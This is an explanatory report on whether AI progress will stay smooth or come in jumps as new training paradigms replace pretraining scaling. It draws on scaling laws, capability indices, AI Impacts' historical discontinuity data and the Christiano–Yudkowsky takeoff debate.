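# Does dependence on new paradigms make AI progress more discontinuous?

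## What counts as a jump, and where AI's gains have come from

Forecasters have long disagreed about whether AI abilities will keep rising along a fairly steady curve or one or a few discoveries will suddenly lift them far above the old trend. The disagreement matters mostly because it affects how much warning people would get. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of the arguments, associates a sudden advance towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) with very sudden and surprising events, one party gaining a lead so large that nobody else could check it, and a single high-stakes deployment.

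A newer version of the dispute concerns the source of recent gains. Until about 2024, developers improved language models mostly by training larger ones on more text, and the results followed smooth curves. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, and much of its improvement came from a different kind of training. If AI progress periodically requires new methods like this, the earlier curves may be a poor guide to future progress.

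### From predicting text to solving problems

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The first stage of training, pretraining, sets those numbers. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers to make those tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

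The score for this stage is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A model that gave the right word a one-in-four chance scores 1.39 on it, and a model that gave it an even chance scores 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average of these scores over every token in a test text.

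Loss falls in a regular pattern, called a scaling law, as developers use more compute (processing power) for training. In its simplest form, loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and a is a small positive number. If a = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts 11% from what remains. (More careful versions add a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly.) To keep loss falling at a steady rate, a developer therefore has to keep multiplying compute at a steady rate. Better algorithms also help by reaching the same loss with less compute.

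A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but much less good at carrying out requests. Later training, which includes reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable tasks, changes this. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Since no person has to grade the attempts, a developer with enough compute and checkable problems can run it at very large scale.

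Gains from this stage can also look surprisingly regular. Microsoft AI (2026) describes training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by plain scaling of pretraining, followed by RL designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Log-linear usually means that each doubling of training steps improves performance by roughly the same amount. The pretraining law has a similar shape, with a different quantity on the horizontal axis. This is one developer's account of one model, but it suggests that gains from RL are also smooth once it works.

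A model trained heavily in this way is called a reasoning model because it learns to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers, trying approaches, checking them, and dropping those that fail. This also gives developers another use for compute, since a model can now use a great deal of it to answer a single hard question.

### Two yardsticks for finished models

Log-perplexity, or loss, measures the raw pretrained model, so it does not capture what RL adds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point and notes that loss can still help to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends. Comparing finished models requires other measures.

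One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. A statistical model places the capability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale, so systems can be compared even if they have few tests in common. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This relies on an assumption about how capability turns into test scores, and a different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

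The other is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over any shorter task to the model. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or higher.

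When Epoch AI launched its index, ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. The same models can therefore show linear progress on ECI and exponential progress on time horizon, so whether a new model counts as a jump depends on which trend we treat as normal.

### What makes a method a paradigm

In this debate, a paradigm is a basic way of turning compute, data and research effort into capability, which researchers refine through many small improvements. Pretraining clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether RL on verifiable tasks is a second paradigm or another improvement to the existing one.

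Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, leans towards a single paradigm in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He holds that the intelligence of modern systems comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and that other methods are mostly ways of using that intelligence. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and later training as helping the model access it. On this view, o1-preview was a much better way of using what developers already had.

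A good part of AI's improvement seems to come from work done outside pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good underlying predictors, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did across the overall frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If gains came only from better predictors, these scores should not have risen much. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, and Pachocki could reply that better later training only draws out abilities the predictor already had.

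For judging continuity, it is probably more useful to ask which method supplies most of the gains than which one is fundamental. A paradigm handoff then happens when a new paradigm replaces an older one as the main source of improvement. Ivanov's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for a handoff, and its interval extends to both sides.

### Measuring a jump in years

"Sudden" is a vague word, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) replaced it with a quantity. The group collected long records of technological progress, from bridge spans to explosives, and measured each advance by how many years early it came:

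years early = (new level − last level) ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last level

Dividing the advance by the old pace converts it into years of progress at that pace. The subtraction removes the progress expected under the old trend.

Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year and the best model scores 140. Six months later, a new model scores 165. The 25-point gain would have taken two and a half years at the old rate but took half a year, so the new model is a jump of two years. A score of 145 would have been exactly on trend.

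AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals 100 years or more. Nuclear weapons were a very large discontinuity, equal to about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The hypothetical model above would not count as a discontinuity.

These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, at 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.6, a gain of roughly 15 points in a year. At that pace, a ten-year jump would be 150 points in one release, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. No plausible model would gain that much, but a jump of two or three years would still disrupt many plans.

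The measure also depends on which trend the analyst fits. AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it treated progress as linear or exponential, but none when it fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The measure can mislead when a trend starts at or near zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts excludes cases like that. A similar problem arises in AI when every earlier model scored close to zero on a benchmark. The first model to make headway on it will look like an enormous jump, however fast general ability is improving.

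### Jumps, bends and steep curves

A trend can also start to rise faster without a jump in level. AI Impacts compared land speed records with a linear trend across all records and found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. But the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of the first jet-propelled car. Some advances produce both a jump and a faster trend. In 1987, a new superconducting material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate of improvement then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year.

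*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a recent bend in AI progress. It fits two straight segments to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models and finds that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Whether that was a discontinuity depends on the definition. Some writers on AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it) count a sudden step in the rate of progress as well as a sudden step in its level. Others count only steps in level, so people who agree on the data can still disagree about whether it shows a discontinuity. This report therefore uses "jump" for a sudden rise in level and "slope change" for a lasting change in rate. Analysts have to allow for both when they fit curves. For example, one of the fits Epoch AI tried on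 its capability data gives reasoning models and earlier models separate lines, which allows for a shift in level as well as a change in slope.

Sparse data can make a faster trend look like a jump. If a trend speeds up to seven times its old rate, an observer who checks monthly sees seven months of progress at the old rate in one month, and records a six-month discontinuity. An observer who checks every two years sees fourteen years of progress and records a twelve-year discontinuity, which crosses AI Impacts' threshold even though the trend only sped up. Outsiders see AI mainly through model releases, so the gaps between releases affect how discontinuous progress looks to them.

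Progress can be continuous and still be fast. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, where every spot on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the spots a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The post discusses a model of takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Such a path could be continuous. Similarly, AI Impacts says that when AI helps to improve AI, each step would be only a little faster than the one before. That is not strictly a discontinuity, but people living through it might not notice the difference.

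The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that needs no measure of intelligence. As AI Impacts records it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A world that went straight from ordinary growth to doubling within a year would fail the test. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% needs over 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring far faster world growth than any in living memory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so a takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate in Bostrom's terms. Christiano's test also tracks economic effects, which need not move in step with AI's abilities. If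 regulation or slow adoption held output back, AI could make a large jump in the laboratory and output might barely change.

### If the input trend fails

Forecasts of smooth progress usually rely on an input that changes smoothly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, counts compute trends and the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs that carry real predictive signal, but it also calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. The argument that many small contributions add up to a steady curve has been easiest to make while one paradigm was turning more and more compute into lower and lower loss. If more pretraining yielded very little and the next large gain depended on a method nobody has found yet, a large research field might still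 find new methods often enough to keep the curve steady. Alternatively, the smoothness might have come from pretraining itself, in which case progress would come in jumps or stall until the next discovery.

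## The case that AI progress stays smooth

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for smooth progress, which does not depend on scaling laws. Christiano argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself. He also argued that an AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

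The argument depends on new paradigms having precursors and on those precursors being useful. A precursor that stayed in a laboratory and did nothing useful would give no warning, so its successor would still come as a shock. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff, mostly disputes the claim that precursors will be useful.

When a better product becomes possible, competition leads some company to build it. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs better and better products but, through an oversight, has no sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. This can only happen to a firm that has neglected profit for years. AI companies want profit, so they shouldn't overlook a simple change that would make their product ten times better.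 Christiano answers the standard counterexample, the leap from chimpanzees to humans, in the same way. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly increase their ability at both, whereas AI developers select directly for usefulness.

AI Impacts makes a related argument about price. Suppose today's best guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times more to make the faster gun. Top firing speed would jump, but the new gun would also be much more expensive, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as theory and isn't sure how well history supports it.

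The theory also assumes that the manufacturers know the threshold is there. Nobody will spend heavily to reach a level of performance that nobody suspects is special, and the point at which a new AI training method starts to work may go unsuspected until someone reaches it. Christiano himself allows that the theory could fail, and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to the same blog post.

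### Adding up many advances

A different argument for smoothness comes from statistics. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of N independent advances, whose sizes have mean m and standard deviation s (roughly, how far a typical advance strays from the mean). Means add, so the year's expected progress is N × m. Variances add too, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the year's total strays from its expected value by about s × √N. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative fluctuation:

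relative fluctuation = s ÷ (m × √N)

If the standard deviation of the size of advances (s) is about equal to their mean size (m), total yearly progress fluctuates by about 10% when there are a hundred advances a year and by about 50% when there are four.

Measured in years early, even the second figure is fairly small. With an average of four advances a year, a year one standard deviation above average brings a year and a half of normal progress, which puts the field half a year ahead. A year two standard deviations above average puts it a full year ahead. Having few advances is therefore enough to make progress uneven, but a leap of five or ten years would require the formula to fail in some other way.

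That can happen in at least two ways. One is that the advances aren't independent. If many of them rely on the same new chip or idea, they tend to be large or small together. With a correlation of ρ between each pair, the fluctuation becomes (s ÷ m) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N). At ρ = 0.1, a hundred advances fluctuate by 33%, about as much as nine independent ones, and adding more can't bring the figure below about 32%.

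The other is that one advance is far larger than the rest. Imagine a hundred advances a year, each worth 1 point, except that each has a one-in-500 chance of being worth 100. In about four years out of five, there is no big advance and the total is 100. Most other years have one, and the total is 199. Somebody who watched this field for three years would more often than not see no variation and might conclude that its progress was smooth. The formula still holds with the true s, which is 3.7 times the mean, but nobody could learn that value from years without a big advance.

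Real distributions of this kind can be worse. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that an advance exceeds size x falls off only as x^(−α). When α is below 2, the standard deviation is infinite, so the formula doesn't apply. Averaging still helps if α is above 1, but slowly. At α = 1.5, going from four advances a year to a hundred narrows the fluctuations about threefold, compared with fivefold under the ordinary formula. When α is below 1, the largest advance remains a sizeable part of the total however many others there are.

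*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies the many-contributions argument to AI without the algebra. Thousands of researchers now work on general AI capabilities with billions of dollars a year, and the paper predicts that their work will split into streams that tackle separate subproblems. Where the solutions can substitute for one another, overall progress is a sum, and its variance shrinks as long as the streams are at least partly uncorrelated. The paper adds that researchers try the easy ideas first, so a single insight with a huge effect becomes harder to find over time.

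Jumps are also limited when solutions have to work together. If a job has ten steps of equal length and a breakthrough makes one of them instantaneous, the whole job takes only 10% less time, because the other nine steps take as long as before. No breakthrough on that step alone could save more, and this limit holds even if the solutions aren't independent. But if nine steps are already very fast and the tenth takes up nearly all the remaining time, a breakthrough on the tenth makes the whole job much faster at once.

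### What happened in other technologies

If heavy effort smooths progress, we should see this in older technologies. The AI Impacts survey, which supplied the years-early measure, is the main attempt to check. The group gathered candidate cases from its own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, for which it offered a bounty. For each case, it picked a measurable quantity and recorded every point that came at least ten years early. It called a discontinuity robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

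A study of 38 trends in 21 areas found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them equal to at least a century. Most of these came from patchy or ambiguous data. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events account for all 14. The ten include nuclear weapons, a new superconductor, the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Telecommunications capacity and the energy of particle accelerators showed no discontinuity of even ten years.

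Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The researchers treat this as a loose upper bound on the base rate because they looked for trends that might contain jumps. It is not a strict bound, since they followed some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Averaging across trends gives a rate of about 0.1% a year, or around 3% over thirty years. Pooling every year of every trend gives a lower rate, 0.02% a year, because thousands of poorly documented years then count as smooth.

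After reporting AI Impacts' results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. On average, 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, and these made up 14% of all the progress. That looks like a heavy tail, at least in a sample that the group chose for its jumps. Grace lists the full distribution of step sizes among the things still to work out, and it's probably the most useful evidence that the many-contributions argument lacks.

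The survey gives more support to Christiano's point about competition. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends tracked something close to the product's actual purpose, and AI Impacts found two discontinuities among them, neither of them large. Six is a small number, but individual cases also fit Christiano's point. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and her owners never filled her holds. The Paris Gun of the First World War shot about 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was around one mile, and the German army seems to have wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. In both cases, somebody chose to increase a quantity that others had had little reason to increase, and little sudden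 insight was involved.

Two of the trends concern AI. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year discontinuity, and the largest visible step, in 2007, equaled a little over five years of progress. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest and turned much of the field towards deep learning. Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend was very short.

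AlexNet may be the closest thing in the survey to a shift from one AI paradigm to another. The survey is decent evidence against AI leaping a century ahead in one step, but it provides little evidence about leaps of two or three years, which fall below its threshold.

### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Shah and colleagues adopt an "approximate continuity assumption" in planning how to keep advanced AI safe. They assume that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, without large discontinuous jumps relative to those inputs. This matters for safety because, if capabilities grow gradually, a developer can test safety measures on each model and fix what fails before the next one. If a chatbot could be followed in a single step by a system that replaces all human work, safety measures would have to work on systems nobody had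 ever seen.

The last phrase leaves open how much progress happens per calendar year. If AI takes over much of AI research, research effort could multiply within months and capabilities could follow, and progress would still count as continuous. The paper also allows for surprises, as long as they are rare, stay within narrow skills, and don't take a model from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step.

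Part of their evidence is historical and relies on AI Impacts' survey, so the two are not independent. They also cite studies of how benchmark scores change with scale. One predicted overall scores on broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which could easily separate a mediocre model from a good one. Another predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Neither study found sudden leaps in general ability.

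Progress on individual tasks is less smooth. Researchers call skills "emergent" when they seem absent in smaller models and then appear in larger ones. Shah and colleagues searched this literature for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling and found only a few. They cite GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task from a contest for problems that trip up large models. Each step used roughly ten times the compute of the previous model or more, and smaller steps might well have shown gradual improvement.

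Some emergence also comes from how researchers measure performance. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is scored as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time will produce the whole answer about 3% of the time. At 80% the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Shah and colleagues accept this explanation for most of the dramatic cases, but they don't think it settles the matter. Users want the whole answer, so the all-or-nothing score may matter more, and researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

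The scaling evidence has a more serious gap when the question is about new paradigms. Many of these studies hold the method fixed and vary the amount of compute. That is a sensible way to study scale, but it can't show what happens when the method changes. The papers concede that including improvements made after pretraining might show larger jumps, and that such improvements can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is one of them.

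### The threshold objection

Shah and colleagues find arguments about thresholds the most compelling reason to think future AI might still jump in capability. A model may need a certain level of coherence in its reasoning before it can do much with long problems, and reaching that level may give it many abilities at once. They cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its steps before answering, as a precedent. The technique starts to beat direct answering only once models reach a certain size.

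They reply that the threshold is the point where one smooth curve overtakes another, since the average performance of chain-of-thought prompting improves smoothly with scale. They add that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely show discontinuities, so crossing a threshold in AI will probably have little effect.

The second part of the reply seems weaker than the first, because thresholds lie behind several of the largest jumps in the historical record, including the first non-stop Atlantic flight. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner six years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead to be included in the survey. But the crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years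 without affecting the record, until one with enough range crossed in 1919 at about four times the speed of the best liner. Most thresholds may well be harmless, as Shah and colleagues suppose, but when a very large jump does happen, a threshold seems quite likely to be involved.

AI could plausibly have a similar structure. A model might improve for years at planning, coding and recall but remain too error-prone to finish long tasks, and a modest gain in reliability would then make all of those skills useful at once. Such a jump needn't be a surprise. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets gain speed and range could have forecast the sudden jump that intercontinental missiles brought in 1957. Forecasters would have to track each component skill as well as the headline score.

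### What has to stay steady

None of these arguments strictly requires pretraining to keep working forever, and Christiano's depends least on any one method. If a new paradigm replaces pretraining, its early versions should be worse than its later ones, and competition should still bring out the early ones first. The level of the best available AI is then the higher of two curves, one for each paradigm. If the new curve starts below the old one and climbs faster, the best available level starts rising faster where they cross, but it doesn't jump. A jump requires the new method to start above the old one, or to stay unusable until it is well ahead, as the aircraft did.

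Shah and colleagues assume a lasting paradigm, but they define it very broadly, as the use of growing compute and data for learning and search, aided by better algorithms. This definition includes reasoning models. Their examples of something outside it are systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human minds. They say that a real paradigm shift could break the historical argument for continuity and would force them to rethink their whole approach. They also allow that a very different training technique within the paradigm could have its own scaling law and start from a discontinuously higher level, though they consider this unlikely. Most of the transitions that people now worry about would fall within the paradigm, so the case for smooth progress through them depends on that judgment.

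The strength of the continuity assumption also depends on what counts as an input. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses a single input called effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. If capabilities rise smoothly with effective compute, a much better algorithm doesn't break the trend, because it appears as a jump in the input. People living through it would still notice the jump. The continuity assumption avoids this problem because its inputs include research effort instead of algorithm quality. It is therefore a stronger claim, because it implies that steady effort yields discoveries at a reasonably steady rate.

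Rough estimates suggest that compute has contributed somewhat more than algorithms to that steadiness. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these gave developers roughly eleven times more effective compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, compute supplied about 57% of the growth and algorithms the other 43%.

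If the algorithmic part came from only four advances a year and fluctuated by 50%, while spending on compute grew steadily, total growth would fluctuate by only about 21%, since compute would account for more than half of it. If extra compute then stopped producing progress, average growth would fall by more than half and the fluctuation would return to 50%. The continuity view can therefore survive the end of pretraining only if something replaces compute's steady contribution. That could be a new method that also improves predictably with more compute, or a large enough supply of separate discoveries for their fluctuations to average out.

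## The case that needing new paradigms makes jumps likelier

If extra pretraining compute stopped paying off, developers would depend more heavily on new methods, and several writers doubt that new methods would arrive smoothly. The argument has four steps:

1. The steady input behind recent progress, mainly the scaling of pretraining, is losing force.
2. A small number of separate discoveries will replace it.
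3. Each discovery is worth a lot compared with a year of ordinary progress.
4. AI progress will therefore come in larger steps.

The argument also depends on most of a discovery's value coming quickly. Pretraining was very valuable, but its value took years to arrive because developers had to build larger and larger models. Yudkowsky's reason to expect quick gains is that nobody invests heavily in a method until it works. Another possible reason is that developers could immediately use hardware they already own for a new method. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes adds that very little research may remain once the right method starts to look impressive.

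Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's arguments don't depend on the claim that pretraining is running out. Yudkowsky's doesn't because a better method can overtake one that is still improving. Byrnes's requires only that language models stop short of superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially everything), however low their loss falls. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) left open whether pretraining is running out. Returns might be "mostly dead", or they might only look disappointing because GPT-4.5, perhaps the one model with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, lacked good reinforcement learning on top. The faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026 counts against the claim.

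Byrnes and Yudkowsky also rely on different parts of the argument. Byrnes thinks that one fairly simple but enormous discovery is missing. Yudkowsky can allow for many insights, as long as the last one makes most of the practical difference.

Progress can depend on a few discoveries without coming in enormous jumps. Suppose discoveries supply all progress and come every two years on average. Each then adds about two years of average progress, and if models stay at about the same level in between, it will look like a two-year jump. Here, a jump's size in years roughly equals the wait before it. If steady small improvements supplied half of all progress, the jumps would be about one year each. A ten-year jump would take a very long wait or a discovery much larger than the others.

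### Who pays for the crude version

In a written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse AI might well come first. He thought this could be irrelevant, because the worse AI might not be the one whose exciting result leads a company's board to put $100 million into scaling it up. In that case, the precursor stays small while the better version gets the money, so the public sees a much larger difference between them than the difference in ideas would suggest.

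He also argued that a share of the ideas doesn't produce an equal share of the results, so an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights wouldn't have 95% of the final system's ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, contained only a little innovation relative to earlier AI, on Yudkowsky's account, but still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He doubted that anyone could find a paper that had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and produced a currency with a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a slightly lower speed.

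These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Yudkowsky picked famous successes, which are more likely than other technologies to have far outperformed their precursors. And a missing precursor doesn't guarantee a sudden rise. Bitcoin launched in 2009 and handled fewer than a thousand transactions a day on average in 2010, so its use grew over years even though the idea was complete at launch.

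Yudkowsky's argument from evolution is more serious. Christiano had explained the leap from chimpanzees to humans by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Yudkowsky replied that the leap is still evidence about which minds are possible. Natural selection added relatively few genes to an animal adapted to chimpanzee life and produced one that could eventually build nuclear plants. So in at least one case, a small change in design brought a very wide range of abilities.

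That doesn't show that AI developers will reach such a place before weaker systems have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky himself allowed that gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its numbers, follows a somewhat smoother path with giant language models because it picks up many shallow patterns across wide domains. So by his account, a jump would be less likely within the current paradigm than on leaving it.

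Some readers of the exchange compared AI with transport. Breeders have raised the speed of horses by perhaps a quarter since the mid-1800s, while other people built cars and aircraft. Anyone who forecast transport from the trend in horse breeding would have been badly wrong. One reader added that a poor early version of a new technology attracts few resources, which leaves more room for rapid improvement when people switch to it.

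Christiano answered that cars replaced horses slowly, and that there were many bad cars well before usable ones. He was willing to expect the same of some better form of AI. He also thought that in large and valuable fields people usually notice a new approach early, and that investment in it reaches a significant fraction of investment in the old one before the new approach takes the lead.

AI investment since 2021 gives some support to Christiano's gradual view. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out in a comment on Byrnes's post that the gradual view predicted massive investment before AGI, while the abrupt view made almost no prediction about it. He thinks the investment was about twice as likely if the gradual view is right. On that estimate, someone who was 95% confident in the abrupt view should drop to about 90%.

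However, most of the money has gone into language models, and Yudkowsky's point concerns the crude version of whatever comes next. The best evidence on that is probably that OpenAI developed reasoning models while pretraining was still the main source of gains. One of the debaters in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took o1 as a sign that the leading developers weren't too locked into their paradigm to innovate when its returns diminished. But o1 built on existing language models, and a method that does so is an easier bet for these companies than one that starts from nothing.

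### Compute overhang

Early investment matters because of compute overhang, meaning hardware already in place that a new method can use at once. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for a promising new method, and its total compute grows fourfold a year. In six months the total doubles, from 101 units to about 200, which is enough to give the new method 100 units without cutting pretraining. The new method's compute can therefore grow a hundredfold in half a year, while a method that already used most of the hardware would need more than three years to grow that much.

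To convert this into years of progress, suppose that a tenfold increase in the new method's compute adds as much progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute did on the old trend. According to the estimates in the previous section, effective compute grew about elevenfold a year on that trend, so a hundredfold increase equals about 1.9 years of earlier progress. If nothing else improved during those six months, the developer would finish about 1.4 years ahead of the old trend.

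The result depends on how fast the developer uses the overhang. If it spread the same increase over two years, it would make 1.9 years of progress in that time and stay almost exactly on trend. A large overhang could therefore fill the gap left by pretraining without producing a visible jump.

It also depends on how much the developer had already invested. If the new method had 30 units of compute when it started to outperform the old one, its compute could grow only about 3.3-fold, equivalent to half a year of progress. If it had 0.1 units, its compute could grow a thousandfold, equivalent to nearly three years. The argument about horses and cars therefore affects how much overhang remains at the crossover, which would be little if Christiano is right that money arrives before then and most of it if Yudkowsky is right that money arrives afterwards.

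A new method's burst of compute growth is temporary, because once the method uses most of the available hardware, its compute can grow only as fast as total compute. Since o1-preview, developers have used some of the room for faster growth by raising reinforcement learning compute much faster than their total compute.

The amount of ability gained from a given increase in compute could also change. In comments on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt estimates that language models currently gain about one standard deviation of human performance for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take a system from the level of an average person to roughly the top 2%. He can imagine the rate rising to four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase around human level, in which case the same hundredfold increase would take a system from average to well beyond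 any human.

Brain size offers one reason to take the steeper rate seriously. AI Impacts describes the argument that, if brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and our hominid relatives, more hardware may bring disproportionately better AI. Greenblatt thinks that making a human brain ten times larger, with time to adapt, would raise IQ by about four standard deviations. He still thinks a very fast takeoff by this route is unlikely, and expects that even if one happened, AI would take months, or maybe weeks, to pass through the human range.

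### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes expects a much larger jump than this. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them, because they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence for such a core is the human brain, especially the cortex, its folded outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. People with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, even though the design has to fit into a fairly small genome and relatively little evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

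Byrnes also notes that people can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours just by trying it, without any research to redesign their brains. He expects one future AI design to learn new work in the same way, without the separate training projects that language models often need.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. People sometimes overlook simple, valuable ideas for a long time, he notes, such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that a problem can resist years of effort and still have a solution that looks elegant in hindsight. He cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

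Current kinds of AI might find the missing algorithm before a small group of people does. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects language models to remain research aids like Google or a programming tool. He also isn't sure he would care, since he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery.

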